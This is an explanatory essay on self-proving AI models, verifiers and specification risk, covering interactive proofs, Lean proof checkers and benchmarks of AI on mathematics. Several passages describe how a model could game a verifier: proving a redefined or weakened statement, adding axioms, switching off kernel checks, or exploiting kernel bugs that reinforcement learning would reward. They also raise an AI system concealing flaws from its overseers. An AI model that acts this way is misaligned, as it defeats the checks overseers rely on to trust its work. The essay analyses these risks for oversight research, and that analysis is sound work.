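# Who writes the verifier? Specifying correctness when AI proves its own work

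## What is a self-proving model, and what does it take for granted?

A self-proving model is a machine-learning model that gives each answer along with a proof that the answer is correct. A separate, much simpler program, the verifier, takes the task, the answer and the proof, and accepts or rejects. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed the idea in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) and trained a small model of this kind. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

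"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" begins with a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but that score is an average over many questions and doesn't guarantee that this answer is right. He could ask for an explanation, but a fluent explanation can also be wrong. If the model supplied a formal proof, Bob could check it by running the verifier and would no longer have to trust the model.

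Bob's position is a small example of what researchers call scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the term. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it to mean making effective use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues applied it to supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. The paper reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. People who work on this problem are drawn to proofs because checking a proof can take far less skill and computing than finding one.

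### Interactive proofs

The underlying theory dates from 1985, when Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier is honest but must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It must also use less computation than an honest prover, since otherwise it could do the work itself. The verifier sends a query, the prover answers, and after a set number of rounds the verifier accepts or rejects the prover's claim.

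A weak machine can catch a false claim by an all-powerful one, largely by making random choices. Suppose a prover claims that the product of two 1000-by-1000 matrices A and B is C. Multiplying A by B in the schoolbook way takes about a billion multiplications. A test due to Rūsiņš Freivalds, used as an example in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), takes about three million. The verifier draws a random vector r of zeros and ones, computes A(Br) and Cr, and compares them. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. Repeating the test with 20 random vectors brings the chance of missing an error below one in a million, with about 6% of the multiplications in the schoolbook method. The prover's power doesn't help it pass the test with a wrong C, because it has to commit to C before the verifier draws r.

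Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes deciding who wins a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. But as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*, the classical results assume a computation already described in exact mathematical terms, for instance as a Turing machine. Their example of a task without such a description is a long legal contract, where human judgment decides whether each passage is correct. They treat that judgment as a black box that the verifier may consult a few times, and they build proof systems for some such tasks, for example those where a small share of mistaken human answers would not change the result.

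### The definition

Amit and colleagues write that "we must first define correctness" before saying what it means for a model to prove its own correctness. They define it using a function F∗, the ground truth, which assigns to each input x its one correct output F∗(x). (A more general version allows several correct outputs, or none.) A specification is an exact, formal statement of which answers count as correct for a task, and F∗ is the specification in this framework. If inputs x are drawn from a distribution μ, and y is the model's output on x, the model is α-correct when Pr[y = F∗(x)] ≥ α.

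A verifier V for F∗ must satisfy two conditions.

- Completeness: there is an honest prover that, on every input x, gets V to accept the correct answer F∗(x) with probability 1.
- Soundness: for every input x, every wrong answer y and every prover whatsoever, V accepts with probability at most s. The number s is the soundness error.

Both are worst-case guarantees about the verifier alone. Verifiability is a property of the model, averaged over inputs. It is the probability that, for an input drawn from μ, V accepts the model's own answer after querying the model about it. A model is β-self-proving if its verifiability is at least β.

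Such a model must also be right most of the time, and the derivation takes one line. Whenever V accepts, the answer is either right or wrong, so

β ≤ Pr[V accepts] = Pr[V accepts and y is right] + Pr[V accepts and y is wrong] ≤ Pr[y is right] + s.

If a model is β-self-proving and its verifier has soundness error s, then Pr[y is right] is therefore at least β − s. For example, a 0.96-self-proving model whose verifier has soundness error 0.01 answers at least 95% of inputs correctly.

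The soundness condition matters more to Bob than the model's average verifiability. If verifiability is only 0.6, the verifier rejects the model's answer on four questions in ten, and Bob has to try again or look elsewhere. But on any given question, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, no matter which model produced it or how hard someone trained that model to deceive.

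Amit and colleagues also point out that F∗ appears only in the first sentence of their definition of verifiability, where they fix "a verifier V for a ground-truth". One can measure β by running V and counting acceptances, without knowing the right answer to any question. This is convenient, but it relies heavily on the assumption in that first sentence that V is a verifier for F∗.

### The greatest common divisor

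The paper's example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given whole numbers. Take 212 and 159. The prover claims 53 and sends along two more integers, 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides 212 (it goes in four times), that 53 divides 159 (three times), and that

1 · 212 − 1 · 159 = 53.

The verifier then accepts. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives a short argument for why these checks are enough. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides 1 · 212 − 1 · 159, which is 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. The two divisions have already shown that 53 is a common divisor, so it is the greatest.

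The verifier uses no randomness and never accepts a false answer, so its soundness error is zero. If the prover outputs 51 for 212 and 159, the divisions leave remainders of 8 and 6. If it outputs 1, the divisions succeed, but no coefficients satisfy the equation, because any sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. Completeness follows from Bézout's identity, which guarantees that suitable coefficients exist for every pair of positive whole numbers. For 46 and 39 they are −11 and 13, since −506 + 507 = 1. An extended version of Euclid's algorithm finds the coefficients, and the verifier needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions to check the answer.

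The pair (1, −1) is a certificate, meaning evidence that comes with an answer for a verifier to check. Programmers used certificates long before anyone asked a language model for one. McConnell and colleagues describe how, in 1993, a researcher sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher a graph and a drawing of it with no crossing edges. Their software library, LEDA, had reported that no such drawing existed. The algorithm was well known to be correct, but their implementation had a bug, which took them some days to find. They then changed the program to give a certificate with every "no", in the form of a small piece of the graph that clearly cannot be drawn without a crossing.

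If the divisor verifier checked only the two divisions and not the equation, it would still reject 51 and accept 53, but it would also accept 1 for every pair. For the specification "y divides both inputs", this verifier has zero soundness error and perfect completeness, and it doesn't need a certificate. A model that always answers 1 has a verifiability of 100% against it, and the inequality above correctly implies that the model is 100% correct at finding common divisors. But on pairs drawn uniformly from a large range, the same model would give the greatest common divisor about 61% of the time.

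The shortened specification is too permissive because it accepts answers that the person who set the task did not want. A specification that rejects wanted answers is too strict, and one that accepts exactly what that person meant to accept is faithful. Soundness cannot show whether a specification is faithful because it defines a wrong answer as one that F∗ excludes, so any error in F∗ carries over to the guarantee.

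The published proof system has a small gap of its own, because its verifier can accept a negative answer. As Amit and colleagues write the rule, the verifier accepts y if y equals the combination of the two inputs and divides them both. With inputs 212 and 159 and coefficients −1 and 1, the combination is −212 + 159 = −53, which divides both inputs, so the rule as written accepts −53. McConnell and colleagues avoid this by requiring a nonnegative answer. The slip is harmless, since any reader will assume that y must be positive. Some algebraists would not call it a slip, because in more general number systems they define greatest common divisors only up to sign. Whether this verifier is sound therefore depends on how one defines the task, even though it performs only five operations on whole numbers.

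### Training a model to prove its answers

A verifier does not make a model able to satisfy it. Amit and colleagues offer two training methods.

Transcript learning needs a supply of conversations in which the verifier accepted the answer. The model learns to reproduce these transcripts token by token, first the answer and then the prover's side of the exchange. For the greatest common divisor, the extended Euclidean algorithm can generate any number of transcripts. Where solving a problem is hard, one can sometimes generate a proof first and then a problem to fit it, though "Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" warns that a model may then learn patterns specific to the generator instead of a general skill. The paper proves that transcript learning converges on a self-proving model under simplifying assumptions, including concavity, that real neural networks do not meet.

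Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback does not use transcripts. The model produces an answer and a proof, the learner runs the verifier, and the training step makes that output more likely only if the verifier accepts. The model must already succeed sometimes for there to be anything to reinforce, so transcript learning comes first.

They tested both on a very small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, which learned from pairs of integers up to 10,000. They wrote the integers in base 210, because earlier work by François Charton had found that transformers learn this task better in a base with many prime factors. On 1,000 pairs that the model had not seen in training, the results were these:

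| Training method | Answer correct | Answer correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no proofs | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Correctness hardly changes from row to row, but the share of proved answers varies widely. After plain transcript learning, the model answered nearly every question correctly but could not prove its answer on almost two in five. Reinforcement learning closed about half of that gap, but the single run took a month and four days on one graphics processor. Showing the model some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm during training worked far better, and runs took about 75 minutes. The model also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than its training examples showed, so it had not merely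 memorised how to carry out those steps.

This demonstration uses a problem that Euclid solved, and nobody needs a neural network for it. But the second method is used much more widely. Amit and colleagues count reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers now use on full-scale language models in many domains, as an implementation of it. The shortened verifier therefore illustrates a practical problem. Training against it would reward the answer 1, which is much easier to learn, exactly as much as the answer 53.

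### What people have to supply

Amit and colleagues openly state what their theory assumes. The verifier is "manually-defined (as opposed to learned)", unlike in projects that train the verifier too. It is an algorithm "tailored to a particular ground-truth capability", so a verifier for greatest common divisors can't check anything else, and in their current methods each capability also needs its own trained model. The verifier's small soundness error is "formally proven (by a human)" from its code. They write that the question of which settings admit such a verifier is "beyond our scope".

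That is a reasonable starting point for a paper about training, but it leaves people with several tasks before the first training step. They must decide what F∗ is, devise a form of certificate, write V, and prove that V is sound for F∗. McConnell and colleagues, who know of more than a hundred algorithms that produce certificates, call thinking up an appropriate one "an art form that is still developing". They also say that a simple checker is not enough, because the user must understand why the certificate proves the answer. Later theory has kept the same starting point. Zhang and colleagues replace the algorithmic verifier with a fallible person who spot-checks a language model's argument, but they still assume a bound on how often each check lets a false claim pass, and every application has to supply that bound.

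Mathematicians can hand over part of this work to a proof checker, a general program that confirms that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. The formal statement is the specification. It gives the theorem to be proved, with its definitions, in a language that a computer can check. The best-known proof checker at present is the core, or kernel, of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics and proofs. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, notes from a lecture that Cameron Freer gave at MIT, puts the kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. Other programmers have written independent kernels because a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that neither would have caught alone (Lean, 2026). With a proof checker, nobody has to write and verify a new program for each theorem, but somebody still has to write the theorem. Freer calls the remaining danger specification risk, meaning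 that the formal statement may not be what its author meant. No kernel can remove this risk, because a kernel checks the proof only against the statement, not against the author's intention. For example, Lean will accept a valid proof that 1 divides 212 and 159 even if somebody wanted the greatest common divisor.

Engineers have long separated defining what a system should do from checking whether it does it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also separates them, with one chapter on "Defining the system's purpose" and another on "Assessing if the system works as specified". Self-proving models are a proposal for the second task. How much they can help with scalable oversight depends on how hard the first task is by comparison, how often people get it wrong, and whether AI systems can take it over without bringing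 back the need for trust that the proof was supposed to remove.

For some tasks, defining a correct answer looks easy. Amit and colleagues mention one in passing, counting the primes up to a given number x. The specification fits on one line, and a schoolchild can follow it. The answer for a hundred million is 5,761,455, and computing it by hand would take years. If most of the work people want from advanced AI is like this, then writing the verifier is a minor chore. Chen and colleagues' example of a legal contract is much harder to specify, since a lawyer who tried to write down in advance, exactly and completely, which contracts count as correct would already have done much of the drafting.

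## Which parts of a verifier must be made anew for each task?

Writing a verifier involves three jobs: stating which answers are correct, choosing a certificate that is quick to check, and programming the check. Amit and colleagues did all three by hand for the greatest common divisor. Oversight by proof would take a great deal of skilled labour if every new task required this. But complexity theorists have known since about 1990 how to do the last two jobs once for a huge class of problems, provided that somebody has stated each problem exactly.

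### A general recipe and its price

In the method that comes with Shamir's theorem on interactive proofs, someone describes the problem exactly, a program translates the description into a logical formula, and a fixed protocol checks whether the formula is true. Shamir built on a simpler protocol that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had found shortly before. A tiny example of that simpler protocol shows why it doesn't matter what the formula is about.

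Suppose a prover claims that "x or y" is true for three of the four ways to set x and y to true or false. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes the polynomial x + y − xy, and the claim becomes that the polynomial's values over the four settings add up to 3.

1. The prover adds up over y alone and sends what is left, x + 1. The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3.
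2. The verifier draws a random number for x, say 5. Since x + 1 is then 6, the prover must now show that 5 + y − 5y adds up to 6 over y = 0 and y = 1. It sends 5 − 4y, whose values are 5 and 1.
3. The verifier draws a random number for y, say 7, and works out the original polynomial at x = 5, y = 7 for itself. It gets −23, which is also the value of 5 − 4y at 7, and accepts.

A prover who claims 4 instead of 3 must begin with a different line, because the values of x + 1 don't add up to 4. Two different lines cross in at most one point. Unless the verifier draws that point, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round, and in the last round the verifier does the arithmetic itself. The real protocol works modulo a large prime, so the verifier is very unlikely to draw a point where the lines cross. Longer formulas need more rounds and curves of higher degree, but the verifier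 follows the same program whatever the formula is about. Shamir extended the method to formulas containing "for every" and "there is", which can express any problem solvable with polynomial memory.

The recipe can require an enormous amount of computing from an honest prover. In the first round the prover has to add up the formula over all the settings of the other variables, and a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ settings. Shamir's theorem allows for this by giving the prover unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a protocol whose honest prover needs only polynomial time in the size of the computation, but it saves the verifier much work only if the computation splits into many parallel parts. A certificate designed for one problem can still take far less computing to produce. Euclid's algorithm, for example,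 gives the coefficients for the greatest common divisor with almost no extra work. For these problems, such certificates can save a lot of computing, but they aren't needed to make checking possible.

The recipe is also no use for a task without an exact description, such as Chen and colleagues' legal contract.

Mathematicians can likewise reuse the same proof checker for every problem, and only the formal statement has to be new. People who test AI systems on mathematics have tried both this approach and the older one of writing a separate program for each problem.

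### A program for each problem

A bespoke verifier is written by hand for a single task or kind of answer. For *MathConstruct*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) wrote one for each of 121 competition problems that ask for a mathematical object with certain properties. One problem asks for an n-by-n matrix with zeros on the main diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and rank at most 3, meaning that every row is a combination of the same three rows. Putting (i − j)² in row i and column j works. The entry is zero when i = j and positive otherwise, and since (i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j², each row is a combination of the rows 1, 1, 1, …; 1, 2, 3, …; and 1, 4, 9, …. Finding this matrix takes an idea, but a short Python function can check its size, diagonal, signs and rank.

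Here the object is its own certificate, so someone only has to state the conditions and program them. In practice that is one job, because the checking function is the specification. If the function accepts a bad matrix, the programmer may have misunderstood the problem or mistyped the code, and there is no separate formal statement to compare the code with to find out which.

On Balunović and colleagues' team, the person who wrote each problem also programmed a solution and wrote tests, a second team member reviewed the problem, and the team checked that a language model could pass when given the solution. Even so, by the end of September 2025 they had dropped five problems and corrected the checkers for five more. They had also changed many of the questions to fit the format. Only 56 of the 121 problems simply require any object that meets the conditions. For example, where a competition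 problem required a proof that infinitely many such objects exist, the benchmark requires a certain number of examples, which a model could supply without having a proof.

One reason they gave for not using Lean was that even models trained to write formal proofs did badly at it. That reason no longer applies, and neither do the doubts of early 2025 about whether models could write correct verifiers. By October 2026 a model had written an entire proof checker and proved it consistent.

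Two later benchmarks, HorizonMath with 101 problems and FrontierMath: Open Problems with 50, use computational checks on unsolved problems. Both depend on what researchers call a generator–verifier gap, where solutions are hard to find but easy for a computer to check. The problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems come from working mathematicians, and each has its own verifier. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, make four criticisms of this approach. They had a reason to stress the approach's faults because they were introducing a rival benchmark. But Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, so some of the criticism is aimed at his own employer's product.

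Their broadest objection is that most open problems have no such gap. These problems require a proof of a general statement, and no graph, polynomial or algorithm that a model could produce would settle them.

They also object that passing the check is often only evidence that an answer is correct. HorizonMath accepts a formula for a constant if it matches a reference value to high precision, but describes it as a conjecture until someone proves it. This caution is sensible because close numerical agreement can be a coincidence. For instance, e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number but isn't one. FrontierMath: Open Problems also allows verifiers that give strong numerical evidence without a full proof.

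The handwritten code can also misjudge answers. A model could match HorizonMath's reference value by typing out its digits, or by submitting a procedure that finds the number by trial and error. Neither is the formula the problem asks for, so HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such answers. What counts as a formula therefore depends partly on a model's judgment. In July 2026, FrontierMath: Open Problems removed two problems because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". This appears to be a failure of completeness, meaning that the verifiers might reject correct solutions. An evaluator may take a long time to notice such a fault, because a wrongly rejected solution to an open problem looks the same as a failed attempt.

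Finally, a computational check can confirm that an object has the right properties, but a model can't get credit for proving that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems are unsolvable because the object they ask for doesn't exist.

### One checker for every problem

Adamczewski and Bloom's alternative, FrontierMath Erdős, has 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each is a formal statement in Lean, and a model must prove either the statement or its negation.

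Problem 74, on infinite graphs that can almost be coloured with two colours, shows this advantage. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that no two connected points match. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that certain graphs with an infinite chromatic number exist, however tightly one limits how far their finite parts depart from being two-colourable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved this in all six of its attempts by showing that three colours always suffice when the limit is tight enough. A bespoke verifier built to check an example of such a graph would never have received a valid one. Adamczewski and Bloom judge that the six proofs use three distinct arguments, and nobody had to write new code to check any of them.

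In the first official runs, which allowed one attempt and $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 and four other models settled none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the benchmark, lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

A model working for a score might try to cheat, so the benchmark doesn't simply run Lean on whatever the model submits. It uses Comparator, a tool from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator starts with a trusted copy of the statement and compiles the model's submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. It accepts the submission only if three things hold:

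- The submission proves exactly the trusted statement, and every definition behind that statement is unchanged. Otherwise a model could prove something that merely looks similar, or redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial.
- The proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Otherwise a model could assume the result.
- The whole proof passes when Comparator replays it through the kernel from scratch. Otherwise a model could switch off the kernel's checks while compiling its own work.

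Adamczewski and Bloom say they still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox, none of which has to be rebuilt for a new conjecture. They also have to trust the 68 statements, which took separate work. Fifty came from Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. For the other 18, the team used an autoformalization pipeline, software that translates ordinary mathematics into Lean, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, checked each translation against the original. Where the library offered several versions of a problem, he chose the one that represented it best. One library statement was a question about how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. That question has no negation to prove, so the team replaced it with three conjectures, for 5, 6 and 7 colours.

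The answer can depend on which version is chosen. Problem 741, which isn't in the benchmark, uses the word "density", which mathematicians define in more than one way for sets of whole numbers. An earlier AI system disproved part of the problem under one definition and proved it under another, and the question remains open under a third.

Like Shamir's recipe, the general format shifts work onto the prover. A model may find a correct argument and still fail to turn it into a formal proof, often because the argument uses standard results that are missing from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Rebuilding those results can take more work than the argument itself. The format also can't be used for a conjecture that nobody can state using Mathlib's definitions, even with a few short additions. First Proof, another test of AI on research mathematics, avoids both problems by accepting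 proofs in ordinary language. But its second round needed thirty expert referees to review 39 submissions, and it would have to repeat this review for each new AI system.

### When the checker itself is wrong

If everything relies on one kernel, a single bug could undermine every result at once. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle it for nearly a century. Lean accepted Kumar's proof, but it was invalid.

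A week later, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). It explains that the kernel accepted the proof because it lacked a check on one unusual kind of definition. The fault was in the program, not in the logic it implements. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later. The release notes in the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), dated the same day, add that Comparator gave no protection because it relies on the same kernel.

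Kumar's false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust. Nanoda performed the check that Lean's kernel lacked, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof was built to exploit both bugs. Bailey's project had received a report of nanoda's bug and fixed it a week before the report on Lean's, but the repository was tested with the older version of nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report on nanoda. De Moura concludes that a second kernel still helps as long as users keep both up to date, because an attacker then needs two different bugs.

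Lawrence Paulson, a veteran developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, sees the proofs that Lean stores for independent checking as a cumbersome backup that may not work when needed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel. He prefers smaller kernels, like those of HOL Light and similar systems, which assume very little and build features such as recursive definitions on top of the kernel, where mistakes can't cause a contradiction.

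Evidence that came soon afterwards partly answers him. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. In August Selsam reported three further ways to derive a contradiction. The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), records that nanoda rejected the false proofs based on one of these bugs and was unaffected by another, which involved memory corruption, but accepted the false proof based on the third. Independent kernels therefore catch many errors but can accept the same false proof. People looking for bugs found all of these, so none shows a second checker catching a false result in a mathematician's ordinary work.

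The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), notes that all three August bugs needed deliberately constructed input, so they matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source. This is reassuring for most mathematicians but much less so for oversight, because there the untrusted source is the AI system itself, and reinforcement learning from verifier feedback would reward it for exploiting a bug.

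The developers responded by adding more checkers and proving properties of them. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that since October Lean has come with four additional kernels. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. "Consistent" here means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, which is slightly circular, and a compiler bug could still cause errors. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the original algorithm.

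Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds on eight threads. Some AI-assisted projects now exceed 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of using external kernels doesn't scale that far. But a better kernel helps everyone who uses Lean, because they can recheck their old proofs with it, whatever those proofs are about.

Running more kernels will not catch a wrong statement. Karazoupis (2026) demonstrated this in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with a deliberately faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the target, his version required their sum minus the target to equal zero. In Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero, so 6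 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the statement for every even target from 6 upwards. The proof was valid for the statement as written, and it passed all six kernel checks in an online version of Comparator. But when Karazoupis tested 999,998 targets with exact arithmetic, 3 + 3 was the right sum only for 6.

Correcting that formula repairs one statement of one conjecture. A post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), discusses a much larger set of claims, the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. The post recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and adds that in many cases, including this release, nobody had yet done so systematically. Updating the kernel can't establish that a formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. Someone has to compare each statement with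 the claim it stands for, as Bloom did 18 times for FrontierMath Erdős, and each new translation would need its own comparison.

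## Is saying what counts as correct as hard as doing the work?

Thomas Bloom could compare 18 Lean statements with Erdős's problems because each problem was already written down and each statement was short. Settling the conjectures was far harder. If all useful work were like this, people could supply the specifications with little effort. People disagree about whether it is, as part of a long-running dispute over the slogan "verification is easier than generation". The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they use the slogan for several different comparisons.

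### The case for "easier"

In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, John D. Cook (2024) imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible. The security of the internet depends on that difficulty.

Complexity theorists study such differences with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, and most computer scientists believe the reverse is false. If they are right, a computer can check solutions to some problems quickly but can't always find those solutions quickly.

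In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike gives everyday examples of the idea. Spectators can tell who is winning a match far more easily than they could play in it, and choosing the smartphone you prefer is much easier than building one. He acknowledges that there are exceptions. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he says alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is also "a lot easier" to evaluate than to produce.

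Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that are much easier to check than to do, and of tasks that aren't. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in but almost none to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for most people would take years.

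Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and a checker can judge any solution within seconds, judge many at once, give verdicts that closely track quality, and rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them. The last four conditions describe the checker, which no one can build until people have agreed on what a good solution is.

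Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. With an answer key, anyone can grade a competition problem at once, and with enough test cases a computer can grade a program. But somebody has to solve the problem to write the key, and somebody has to choose the tests. A set of tests is itself a specification, and usually one that is too permissive, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. *LLM verification* (2025) sorts checks by the effort they take, and checking whether code passes a particular test takes much less than checking whether it fulfils a specification. Wei's layperson is running a few tests, which show her that photographs load but not whether the site leaks passwords.

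### A program that halts

John Wentworth objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the argument from NP can't show that solutions are easy to check in general, because NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a single line that prints 0 will do. Determining whether someone else's program halts can be much harder. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program. Even short programs can be very hard to judge. For example, a few lines of code can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stop on finding one, so deciding whether that program halts means settling the conjecture.

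Several people replied that the example changes the task, and one suggested a simpler case of the same thing. It is easy to produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but very hard to check that someone else's 2,000-digit number has exactly two if you have to factor it. Checking was the easy part in Cook's example, which used the same numbers. The difference is that Cook's solver is given a number and must find its factors, whereas here the solver can choose any number and so can start from the factors.

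The difficulty disappears if the number is supplied with its factors. Another commenter made this point about halting. In complexity theory, verifying a solution means checking a proof of it, so anyone who submits a program as one that halts should also submit a proof. The verifier can then reject any program whose proof is too hard to check. Every program that halts has at least one certificate, the number of steps it takes, though that number may be too large to use.

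Another reply contains a short proof that, for a fixed question, checking never has to be harder than solving. If some algorithm can work out the answer, the verifier can ignore the evidence and run that algorithm itself. Wentworth's example shows that verification can be impossible when the verifier must judge every possible answer without evidence. This doesn't contradict the proof, because writing some program that halts doesn't answer a question about any particular program.

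### Sending unclear answers back

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models from human feedback, replied in a comment on Wentworth's post that people delegate work successfully without judging every possible answer. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is over by less than a millionth of an inch, you would need very precise instruments to judge it, but you could just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a customer who wants a program that halts can send back any program whose behaviour is unclear.

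Christiano in effect replaces a faithful specification with one that is deliberately too strict. The condition "contains no loops and no function that calls itself" rejects most programs that halt, but every program it accepts does halt, and a quick reading is enough to check it. The method works when someone can find a condition that is easy to check, guarantees the property they want, and still allows useful answers.

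The counter-argument was that some answers may come from a person or system trying to fool the verifier, and a customer who has been fooled doesn't find the case unclear, so doesn't send it back. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that if including an error carried a death sentence, no one would be competent to write papers either.

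Christiano also argued that a flaw may be hard to find but easy to confirm once somebody points it out. He expects overseers to use AI systems to find flaws in other AI systems' work. As evidence that flaws can be easy to confirm, he mentioned the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave. In the results he had looked at, a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly after an explanation. One objection was that people would usually fail to notice flaws that don't fit this pattern, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano answered that one can look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to confirm. He added that disputes about security holes have a natural test, because whoever claims to have found one can carry out the attack.

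Christiano's argument is convincing for flaws that someone can demonstrate, because a working attack proves that the flaw exists. But confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none remain. Another participant described the resulting loop, in which an AI system points out a problem, people fix it, and the system looks again. When it reports nothing more, the work may be free of flaws, or the system may have missed one or concealed it. A proof that a program meets a specification would cover every input at once, but somebody has to write the specification.

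### Three costs in one slogan

"Verification" in this debate can mean stating the condition that an answer must meet, checking one answer against it, or being able to judge any answer that might arrive, without help from whoever produced it. These costs vary independently of one another:

| Task | Stating the condition | Checking one answer | Judging any answer that might arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
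| Factor a 2,000-digit number | One line | A split second | A split second each |
| Write a program that halts | One line | Easy if the program is simple or comes with a usable proof | Impossible |
| Find a diet that is good for most people | One sentence, with "good" left vague | Years | Years for each diet |
| Choose the best refrigerator for one person | Nobody knows how | Uncertain, even after long use | No known method |

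An AI system that proves its answers can make each one much easier to check. The verifier also doesn't have to judge every possible answer unaided, because it can reject any answer without a valid proof. But stating the condition a correct answer must meet is no easier. Most of the argument about halting programs, peer review and underhanded code is about the difficulty of checking one answer or judging every possible one.

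In the discussion that followed his *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth imagines outsourcing part of an app and receiving a large chunk of C code. Formal verification tools could in principle establish that the code does what he wants, but he writes that expressing what he wants in a formal language is, in practice, "as-much-or-more-work" as writing the code. That assumes he understands what he wants well enough to express it, which he says he often doesn't.

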